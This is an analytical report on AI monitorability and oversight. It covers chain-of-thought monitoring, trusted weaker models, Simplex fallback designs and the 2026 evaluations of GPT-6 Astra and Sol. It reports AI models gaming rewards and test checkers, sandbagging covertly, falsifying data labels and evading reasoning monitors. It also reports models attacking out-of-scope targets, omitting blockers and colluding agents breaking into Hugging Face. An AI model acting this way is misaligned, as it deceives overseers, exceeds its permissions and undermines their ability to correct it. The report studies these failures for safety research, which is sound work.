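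The first two favour the smaller, slower model. The third suggested that further training would make reasoning easier to trust. Telling models that someone was monitoring them only slightly raised their control over their reasoning, and prompts optimised to increase that control worked poorly on new kinds of instruction. OpenAI still presented the test as an early warning, because it did not know why control was low or whether that would change.

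By November 2026, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. This does not strictly contradict the March result on training, because that result came from one small model that practised only maths. That kind of training rewards correct answers but does not reward a model for following style instructions while it reasons. Broader training that rewards following instructions could have the opposite effect if the behaviour carries over to the chain of thought. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would take an experiment that varied only the training tasks.

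The change makes the March result a poor basis for a lasting rule. A regulator that had concluded from it that more reinforcement learning was safe for monitoring would have been wrong within eight months. Repeating the controllability test on each new model, and on copies saved at several points during its training, would be more reliable.

Model-generated data also complicates the case for small models. Developers often make a small model more capable through distillation, which means training it on reasoning that a larger model has written. Epoch AI gives distillation as a leading example of how small models catch up. If training on such data raises controllability, a distilled small model could be as capable as a large one but lose some of the monitorability that justified choosing it.

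### Better prediction and unwritten reasoning

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, may require a larger sacrifice than any of the methods so far. Developers measure progress at this stage by perplexity, which is lower, and better, when a model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. If it gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity over the two is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

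OpenAI's November study found that models with lower perplexity before further training can do more reasoning without writing it down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026, on the forum LessWrong) compiles further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and this ability. One likely reason is that ordinary text often gives results without the steps behind them. A model that reads "47 × 86 =" can confidently predict "4,042" only if it can multiply the numbers before it writes anything, so getting better at prediction includes getting better at some unwritten calculation.

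Developers can build a good model without a length penalty, but lower perplexity is a large part of what makes a model good, so giving it up for monitorability would mean accepting a model that is weaker at almost everything. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as it scales them up, though it calls its two proxies imperfect. Taylor and colleagues found a similar trend in UK AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, where many of the properties that support monitorability were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

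Model size may also be an unreliable guide to monitorability. A small model from 2026 might have lower perplexity than a large one from 2024, meaning it predicts text better, and so do more reasoning without writing it out. A rule that capped the number of parameters could therefore favour the less monitorable system. Choosing the smaller of two models should help most when both come from the same generation and had similar training.

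draganover wants every frontier developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, meaning how long a task, measured by the time a person would need, a model can do without written reasoning. OpenAI has already done this. Publishing the figures would cost developers very little compared with giving up better pretraining, and would help customers see when a smaller model still has to write its reasoning out.

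Some architectural changes also raise no-CoT capability, including avoidable ones such as the recurrent depth reportedly used in Astra. Another method, latent chain of thought, replaces written tokens with a small number of numerical internal states, which makes inference cheaper but leaves no reasoning text to read. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) argues that the loss may be smaller than it appears, because monitorability depends more on the structure of the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is written. A customer who gets only text from the model can't examine those internals as a developer can, so the same change could slightly reduce the developer's ability to monitor the model but remove almost all of the customer's.

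### Training models to write informative reasoning

A developer can reward a model for making its chain of thought informative, as well as avoiding harm to it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues do this using mutual information, which here means how much the reasoning helps a reader predict the answer beyond what they could predict from the question alone. This method requires no monitor or examples of misbehaviour.

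During training, the model attempts each question 16 times. For each attempt, the method asks how likely the model was to give its answer after the reasoning it wrote, and compares that with the average likelihood of the same answer after all 16 pieces of reasoning:

reward = log(probability of the answer given its own reasoning) − log(average probability of the answer across all 16)

Suppose a model exploits the loophole in the maths checker by answering −1 regardless of its reasoning. If the probability of −1 is 0.9 after each of the 16 chains of thought, the reward is log(0.9) − log(0.9) = 0. If another answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought but only 0.2 on average, the reward is log(0.8) − log(0.2) = log(4), or about 1.39. The reward is therefore higher when the model's answer depends on its reasoning. The full method also adjusts for the length of the answer and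 caps the reward.

A model also gets no reward when all 16 attempts reach the same correct answer, which could encourage it to vary its answers artificially. The researchers looked for this and found no sign of it.

They tested the reward under difficult conditions, in which the model was also rewarded for convincing a monitor that it was not cheating. On a coding task, the model could pass by writing code that handled only the two tests it had seen, but with the informativeness reward it stopped doing this during training. It never adopted the negative-number cheat in maths, and it produced fewer trivial Lean statements, though some remained. The monitor stayed accurate on all three tasks. The researchers also used Emmons and colleagues' method to score the finished models' reasoning for coverage, from 0 to 4.

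| What training rewarded | Coding | Maths | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the checker | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Passing the checker and satisfying the monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Both, plus informative reasoning | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Coverage was highest with the new reward on every task, and legibility stayed above 3.9 throughout. But on coding and maths, coverage also rose when training rewarded the model for satisfying the monitor, even though the monitor became less accurate. A developer that tracked only coverage would have seen an improvement while its model was learning to deceive the monitor, which is a strong reason to test the monitor's detection accuracy directly.

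The loss in capability is unclear. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model, on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They used an ordinary prompt and two that told the model about the reward, to see whether the model would exploit the reward by copying the answer into its reasoning.

| Prompt | Informativeness reward | Accuracy | Reasoning with two or more copies of the answer |
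|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 91.4% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 81.6% | 3.8% |
| States that predictable answers earn rewards | Yes | 91.3% | 55.1% |
| Explains the reward and how to exploit it | No | 89.8% | 2.0% |
| Explains the reward and how to exploit it | Yes | 90.0% | 26.0% |

The reward came with a loss of almost ten percentage points with the ordinary prompt, but no loss with the most detailed one. The difference may be due to chance in particular training runs, but a developer would want to know which result to expect before using the method on an expensive model. Coverage barely changed, since it was already about 3.8 without the reward.

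The copying deserves more concern than the researchers give it. One sentence about the reward was enough to make the model repeat its answer in more than half of its reasoning, and a more capable model might work out how it earns rewards without being told. The researchers conclude that models can game the reward but mostly do not, because only about 1% of attempts showed an explicit intention to do so and the measured information changed little.

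Bakker and Anwar have since used the same idea as a separate stage after ordinary training. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had deteriorated: one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not deteriorated. A developer that has already used a length penalty could add this stage to recover some of the monitorability it lost, but would still need to test the repaired model on misbehaviour that the training did not include.

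Some gains in monitorability may need no special reward. Earlier work had found that monitorability can improve early in reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* tested this across several model families and kinds of training data, and found that the improvement depends on the data. Variety and the inclusion of instruction-following tasks both mattered. Better reasoning performance did not imply more transparent reasoning.

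Instruction-following data might make a model's reasoning more informative by default but also easier to manipulate on purpose, if such data helps explain why controllability rose in OpenAI's later study. Developers would need to measure both effects before assuming the gain has no drawback.

### When a smaller, slower model is worth its price

The case for running a smaller model for longer still holds within a single generation of models. Smaller size and longer reasoning should both help, since each tends to reduce a model's control over what it writes. The break-even calculation for missed failures can show whether the gain justifies the cost.

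Suppose the large model in the earlier example costs 20 cents per task and the small one 30 cents. They do the work equally well, and each misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks. If the monitor catches 75% of the large model's misbehaviour and 85% of the small one's, switching to the small model means one fewer missed case in every 10,000 tasks and costs an extra $1,000. The switch is worthwhile if a missed case does more than $1,000 of harm.

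The monitor also has to read the extra text. At one cent per 1,000 tokens, reading 10,000 more adds another ten cents per task and raises the threshold to $2,000. If recall improves by only two percentage points, the threshold rises to $10,000. At that level, the switch would make sense for an agent that can delete a company's records, but not for one that drafts routine emails.

An operator should compare this with other uses of the same twenty cents per task, which might pay for a stronger monitor on the large model or a second monitor that checks only its actions. These may be a better use of the money when the misbehaviour takes little reasoning, such as editing a test file, because the smaller model can also do that without writing about it. The extra reasoning is more likely to be worth paying for when the operator is worried about deliberately wrong answers, which a monitor can rarely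 recognise from actions alone.

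## Relying on a smaller, trusted model

The GPT-4o monitor in OpenAI's cheating experiment was weaker than the model it watched, which can be an advantage. A monitor as capable as the agent might let misbehaviour through on purpose, but a developer may have good reason to trust that a weaker model won't. Developers can also use a trusted model instead of the stronger one, or switch to it when something looks wrong.

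### What makes a model trusted

Developers usually trust a model because of what it cannot do, since it is easier to show that a model could not do serious harm, or could not hide the attempt, than to prove that its aims are good. Google DeepMind made this kind of argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. According to an outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), DeepMind claimed that to cause severe harm, a model with bad aims would need both the stealth of the most skilled people and enough awareness of its own situation. DeepMind then used tests on simpler stand-in tasks to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

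Trust based on a model's lack of certain abilities can stop being justified. The reviewers point out that developers are trying to improve many of these abilities because they also make a product more useful. The reviewers want arguments that rely on missing abilities to state what behaviour would show that they no longer hold. A small model that makes up for its size by reasoning for longer is also more capable, so its developer has to test for dangerous abilities at the reasoning effort the model will use in deployment.

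A model can also be trusted for one task and not for another. When a user asks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 about virology, an automatic check sends the request to a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Opus 5 could give less help to someone with harmful plans. But requests to Opus 5 for help with hacking can be sent to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

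### Three uses and what they cost

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to maintain its customer database. A trusted model could make all the changes itself, check a stronger model's changes before they run, or finish the job when an alarm interrupts the stronger model.

If the trusted model does all the work, the company loses some performance on every task and has to give up tasks the model cannot do. The company can use the break-even cost of a missed failure to judge whether that loss is worthwhile. When the trusted model is good enough, using it alone is also the simplest arrangement. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) similarly advises engineers to use a simple controller alone if it meets the requirements, because a backup system adds cost and more parts that can fail.

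Using the trusted model to check the stronger model's actions keeps most of the stronger model's performance. It also adds delay, and the company has to pay for the second model and the staff who review its alarms. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as cases pile up. Past some point, sending the reviewer more cases increases the number of dangerous actions that get through, because the reviewer approves them without proper attention. The paper assumes this fatigue and does not measure it in people. The trusted model may also be too weak to recognise what the stronger model has done, which is harder to see in advance.

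A takeover arrangement reduces performance only when the monitor raises an alarm, but the company still pays for constant monitoring. Every false alarm moves a harmless task to the weaker model. Anthropic accepted many false alarms when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an update had cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, but Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8, the fallback at the time.

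### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well weaker models oversee stronger ones by having them play four games against each other. They measured the models' general ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer's general ability were 400 points lower than that of the model it oversees.

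| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The Debate figure is much higher than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger.

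These estimates already allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose skill at a game rises point for point with general ability, and an overseer has an even chance against a model 400 points stronger. Adding one model halfway between them gives each step a 76% chance, so both succeed 58% of the time. But if the overseer starts with a 9% chance, the same step lowers it to about 6%. A chain of trusted models therefore helps only when the task already favours the overseer.

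In Debate, greater ability helped judges but barely helped debaters. In Backdoor Code, it helped attackers more than guards, mainly because stronger attackers more often produced a backdoor that worked, though they were no better at hiding it. Even the strongest attackers won little more than half their games against the weakest guards, which suggests that the 10% estimate depends heavily on extrapolating to untested models. The games were also simple, and the models deceived because they were instructed to. A company should therefore measure recall on its own tasks instead of inferring it from a gap in general ability.

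A weak checker may also fail for reasons unrelated to the capability gap. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked nine language models to judge whether a reply to one customer had leaked another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was obviously the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every leak with no false alarms, but the models' balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) was only 60.9%, where guessing scores 50%. Stronger models were not clearly better, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

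Much of the problem was that nobody had told the models what to look for. In a further test, an instruction to check whether the value suited the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. These were older models on a narrow task, but the result suggests trying a specific instruction, or an ordinary program, before paying for a stronger monitor. In the hardest version, the leaked value looked just like the customer's own. Xu shows that no monitor, however capable, could detect this leak from a single conversation, because the conversation contains no evidence of it.

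Frontier developers may not yet rely on formal methods of this kind. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using protocols for overseeing stronger systems in production. Developers are starting to apply research on containing models that might subvert oversight, but nobody has demonstrated a full safety argument based on it.

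### The Simplex architecture

Engineers have long faced the problem of using complex systems that they cannot fully verify. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a solution, the Simplex architecture, that pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, more dependable one (summarised in Crenshaw, 2008). If the complex controller is about to cause trouble, the simple one takes over.

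*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but has been proved correct, and the other is fast but unverified. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange items but not add, change or delete them, then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or runs out of time, the slow one does the sorting, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

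A monitor often cannot check in this way whether a flight command is correct, but it can check whether the command would leave the aircraft in a condition that the simple controller can handle. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated main controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the limits of the second, so that the second can always take over. The simple controller does not need to do everything the complex one does, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses for systems that use machine learning.

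### One handover in the air

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

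Throughout a flight, the system predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started this manoeuvre immediately, and compares that path with a map of the terrain. It takes over when the predicted path comes too close to the ground, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear. The complex controller here is a person, but the system would work the same way with a neural network, because its decisions do not depend on why the aircraft is diving.

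The trigger has to act before recovery becomes impossible. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so at 20 metres from a wall it can no longer stop in time. If the monitor takes one second to react, the trigger has to be set at least 45 metres from the wall.

Acting too early is also a problem. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary takeover would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In their requirements, the designers therefore ranked avoiding harm and interference above preventing collisions. They also asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to make the system take over later than an alert pilot would pull up.

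Testing ended in 2010 after 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* credits the system with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, the latest in July 2020.

### What open-ended AI work may lack

The F-16 could return to a known safe state, level or climbing flight away from the ground. Some AI tasks have a safe state too. An agent drafting a report can stop at any point, because an unsent draft harms nobody. But if an agent moving customer records has deleted the old copies before finishing the new ones, stopping it leaves records missing, and a weaker model may be unable to complete the move. The company could create a safe state by keeping the old database until someone has checked the new one.

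*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency shutdowns and rollbacks may not work for agents in unfamiliar situations or for irreversible actions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a formal guarantee for weaker overseers of agents that act in many steps, but the guarantee depends on having some setting cautious enough to eliminate harmful actions.

A reliable trigger is also harder to build for an AI agent than for an aircraft. Instruments measure an aircraft's height and speed, its path can be predicted from physics, and everyone agrees that hitting the ground is a failure. A monitor for an AI agent has to judge from incomplete evidence whether a plan is harmful, and it may have only one action in which to do so. If an agent sends a password to an outsider, a takeover immediately afterwards cannot make the password secret again, even if nobody has used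 it yet.

Even with a good trigger, a trusted language model differs from the simple controller in a Simplex system. Sha requires engineers to verify that this controller works correctly and that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt it. A developer may have shown only that its trusted model is too weak to cause serious harm on purpose. The trusted model also has to read the stronger model's output, which could mislead it.

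Anthropic's switch avoids some of these difficulties because a chatbot's answer doesn't change anything until someone uses it. After a switch, the weaker model handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. But the biology and cybersecurity checks screen for dangerous requests and content rather than for a model with bad aims of its own, so their success would be little evidence that a monitor could catch an agent trying to stop the weaker model from taking over.

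### When mistakes matter more than bad aims

A trusted model can also do serious harm by accident. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument give two examples from conventional software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither failure involved stealth. The software could do this much damage because it had direct access to important systems and the usual controls failed. A weak AI model with the same access could cause similar harm.

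Suppose that in 100,000 tasks a stronger model causes harm once deliberately and ten times by mistake, while a trusted model causes no deliberate harm but makes 50 harmful mistakes. Replacing the stronger model with the trusted one raises the number of harmful incidents from 11 to 50. This reduces total harm only if a deliberate act does more than 40 times as much damage as a mistake.

The objection is therefore decisive when the trusted model makes many more mistakes and a mistake can do about as much harm as sabotage, as with an agent that sends updates to millions of computers. It is weaker for an agent with access to its own monitoring system, because a mistake there might lose a day's logs but a deliberate attack could hide everything the agent did afterwards.

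A weaker model's mistakes are less of a concern when it can only block or flag another model's actions. Any fault it misses would also have gone through without it, unless staff have dropped other checks because they rely on it. If the trusted model instead takes over from a stronger one, its mistakes affect only the tasks it receives, but those may be half-finished and too difficult for it. A company can estimate this risk by interrupting the stronger model at random points in practice tasks and counting how often the trusted model finishes safely. Ordinary mistakes, unlike sabotage, should occur in this test about as often as in similar real work.

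## What deployed frontier models showed in 2026

OpenAI's customers have faced a real choice between a stronger model and a more monitorable one since September 2026, when the company released GPT-6 Astra and kept its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, available. Astra was more capable and broke fewer rules in most of OpenAI's tests, but its written reasoning gave monitors less to go on. (OpenAI later reused the name Sol. Here it always means GPT-5.6 Sol.)

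Customers who stay with Sol give up much more performance on some tasks than on others. In OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scores 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and Sol scores 37.3%. Astra leads by much less on DeepSWE, another coding test (74.1% to 72.7%), and on a life-science test (60.3% to 59.9%).

### How Astra behaved in tests

OpenAI's best-known comparison gave each model hacking exercises that were extremely hard or impossible. The researchers also planted an easier target outside the assignment. A model could get the answer by attacking this target, but had no permission to do so. According to the launch post, Sol attacked the easier target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort. Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products,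 on exercises chosen to tempt them, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

Astra also did better on several other tests in the system card.

| Test | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unauthorised or harmful outcome in workplace tasks, under the usual confirmation rules | 8.0% | 3.0% |
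| Received a severe flag in simulated coding work for OpenAI staff | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI acknowledges that a zero in one test is little evidence of how a model will respond to other temptations. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and AISI did not know how much this had affected Astra's behaviour.

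Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had the same difficulty. In one of its tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning effort, Astra wrote in about half of Apollo's samples that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

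The last row of the table comes from the most realistic of these tests. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and had each model continue from the same point. A monitor for misbehaviour raised 73 severe flags for Sol and 34 for Astra, for actions such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

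A more serious problem with this comparison is that OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the simulation from the models' chains of thought, and Astra's reveals less than the other model's. Astra may therefore have been flagged less often partly because its misbehaviour was harder to detect.

### What monitors could and could not see

OpenAI ran its standard monitorability tests on the newer model, using Sol, the older model, as the monitor. The monitor was given only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything.

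When nobody asked the models to hide anything, the monitor that read only the reasoning and the monitor that saw everything both did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning. The monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra, but only part of that improvement was encouraging. In two groups of tests, Astra's final answers were more open about what had influenced them. In another group, Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding a violation it had been told to commit.

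Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning. When it reasoned at greater length, it was nearly as easy to monitor as Sol in most tests, though a gap remained in tests of destructive actions and in one group of health questions. But customers choose a level of reasoning effort rather than a length, and at medium effort Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test. An operator who switches from Sol to Astra at the same setting therefore loses more monitorability than the equal-length comparison suggests, but could recover some of it by raising the effort.

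Astra was also much better at controlling its reasoning when instructed to. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, it followed instructions about how to reason in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. The comparison uses chains of similar length because models have less control over longer reasoning. AISI ran its own version of the test and got 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

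OpenAI then told the models to misbehave and measured how often monitors detected the misbehaviour. The results were worst for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The table shows recall when OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection.

| Task | Monitor | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on dangerous knowledge | Reads reasoning, looks for sandbagging | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
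| Questions on dangerous knowledge | First layer of OpenAI's production monitor | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| Coding | Reads reasoning, looks for sandbagging | Did not sandbag | 0% |
| Coding | First layer of OpenAI's production monitor | Did not sandbag | 2.1% |

OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Sol would have been far easier to catch, but only with a monitor built to detect sandbagging. The production monitor missed nearly all of both models' sandbagging on dangerous-knowledge questions, even though it was given the whole record.

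Monitors did far better when the misbehaviour was visible. In a test of sabotage in a copy of OpenAI's own systems, Astra almost never got past a sensitive monitor with access to its reasoning and actions. When the researchers told Astra to attack the planted target in the hacking exercises, a monitor with the same access caught every successful attack. A monitor with access only to the reasoning also caught every one at first, but its recall fell substantially once Astra had information that such a monitor was present, even though nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. OpenAI's production system sometimes failed to give sabotage the top priority needed to page its security team.

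In a more encouraging test, OpenAI gave the models hard maths problems to solve secretly while they did other work, choosing problems that Astra could not solve without written reasoning. The monitor noticed every time Astra solved one. OpenAI infers that the danger may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. That inference goes somewhat too far, because the monitor was looking for irrelevant maths, which is hard to disguise. A harmful plan might need only written notes about file names and dates, which could look like part of the job if they left out the harmful intention. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pattern in small models, whose answers depended on their written reasoning even though that reasoning never mentioned a fact that influenced the answers.

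### How much Astra can do without writing

How much a model can misbehave without writing down its reasoning depends on how much it can work out that way. AISI measured this with competition maths problems, rating each by how long a person would need to solve it. Without writing anything down first, Astra had an even chance of solving problems rated at 30.9 minutes, while Sol's figure was 3.6 minutes. The test does not distinguish remembered answers from calculated ones, and AISI warned that Astra's figure might be inflated because some of the problems may have been in its training data.

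AISI also had little time and did not test whether Astra evades monitors, so it made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. It found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases with no clear meaning, though it was generally possible to follow. Outsiders may have less information, because they get summaries of the reasoning instead of the text itself. On long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80% of those summaries were missing.

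By December AISI had a similar estimate. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, Astra could solve problems without written reasoning that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best model tested before it. This six- or sevenfold increase would be notable unless contamination accounted for most of it. OpenAI's own tests also showed Astra doing many more tasks this way than earlier models. The company has no plans to sell a version with reasoning switched off, but the ordinary version could still do part of its work without writing it down.

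### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI regards alignment as the main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring as a second layer. On that view, a model that misbehaves less can be the safer product even if its misbehaviour is harder to spot. The company also stressed that its evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to evade. The launch post attributes the whole finding to such tests, but the system card reports a decline in ordinary conditions too.

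OpenAI also extended the system that monitors Astra inside the company to all external use in which the model operates tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the compute this requires as significant. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can automatically stop work that looks unauthorised. The extra compute is a kind of monitorability tax, but OpenAI uses it to watch a harder-to-monitor model more closely instead of selling one that is easier to monitor.

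The argument works in principle, because a large enough fall in the rate of misbehaviour does outweigh a fall in recall in the expected-loss calculation. But here the evidence for the first depends partly on the second. OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better comes partly from reading its reasoning, and the company has become less confident in that reading. The tests that checked actions directly, such as the one with the planted target, avoid this problem, but a model that suspects it is being evaluated has the most reason to behave well in those tests.

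*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) was less reassuring than the launch post. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote three days after the release that chain-of-thought monitoring had been the company's main way of checking whether alignment carries over to new situations, and that the company was becoming less able to rely on it. He thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI, for instance by securing computer systems. But he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

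### What changed with GPT-6.2

GPT-6.2 did not reverse the trend. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions in Codex greatly reduce these omissions.

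The system card for GPT-6.2 also reports that the new Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An operator who had accepted GPT-6 Astra based on its September results would have had to repeat the assessment within three months.

### The dispute over the cause

If the decline comes from an avoidable choice in Astra's design, OpenAI could make a model that is about as capable and easier to monitor, and a rule could reasonably require one. If the decline comes from capability itself, OpenAI could make a model easier to monitor only by making it weaker.

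OpenAI's researchers mostly blame capability. Tomek Korbak, who had led the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability and was working at OpenAI when it released Astra, attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence, and not to architecture or to direct pressure on the reasoning. Pachocki gives three causes:

- Reasoning is now mixed up with using tools and talking to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the line between what it trains and what it leaves alone.
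- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write nothing.

Only the last two are capabilities. The first is about how OpenAI trains and uses its models, so even Pachocki's account is not purely about intelligence.

The argument about architecture began just before the release, when The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, or repeated passes through the same layers. In a 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak had already said that a move to architectures that reason without text was probably the most worrying prospect for monitoring. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the reported change might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He added that the amount of recurrence seemed limited, and that he worried most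 that OpenAI or its rivals would scale it up until models hardly needed text. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the news very bad if true.

Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If an older model runs through 100 layers before it writes each token, a new one that runs 50 layers twice has the same depth, and one that runs 100 layers twice has double. A model that runs 100 layers a hundred times would be far deeper than either, and could take 10,000 steps in a row without writing a word. The label "recurrent" is therefore little guide to a model's monitorability without the number of passes.

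Larsen then partly retracted his alarm, saying the design was less bad than he had assumed and the increase in unwritten reasoning looked minor. The worry about rivals remained, because a company that believed OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning would have less reason to preserve its own. Outsiders also could not verify Pachocki's figure.

Several critics still doubt that capability explains everything. Control over reasoning nearly quadrupled from Sol to Astra at the same length, and the estimate of unwritten reasoning rose more than eightfold, which is far more than earlier models suggested. OpenAI's March 2026 study found that reinforcement learning reduced control, yet Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning. Astra's training text may also have contained many descriptions of how AI companies monitor their models, which earlier models were less likely to have been trained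 on.

OpenAI answers some of this in the system card. It is fairly confident that training did not directly grade Astra's reasoning to any significant degree, and quite confident that architecture does not explain the rise in control. It also found that control rises with the ability to work without written reasoning. That correlation is compatible with either side, since a change in training could raise both. OpenAI's later laboratory study linked control to reinforcement learning and model-generated data, which makes it harder to treat training as a minor factor.

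The claim about architecture is more credible than the claim about capability, because Pachocki's figure makes it unlikely that recurrent depth explains so large a change. The rest of the explanation is still open, but OpenAI could narrow it down by training two small models that differ only in recurrence, or only in their reinforcement learning tasks, and testing checkpoints saved during training. Until someone does this, nobody can say how much monitorability a developer could recover without giving up capability.

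### How investigators used written reasoning after the Hugging Face attack

Written reasoning can be used both to monitor AI systems and to find out afterwards what went wrong. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) counts the second use as part of oversight. The largest test of that use came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

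METR published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing the answers.

Access logs can show that an agent broke into a server, but they rarely show why, and the motive affects what a developer should do next. If OpenAI had thought the agents wanted the answers, it might have locked those away without reducing the agents' motivation to find out how their work was scored.

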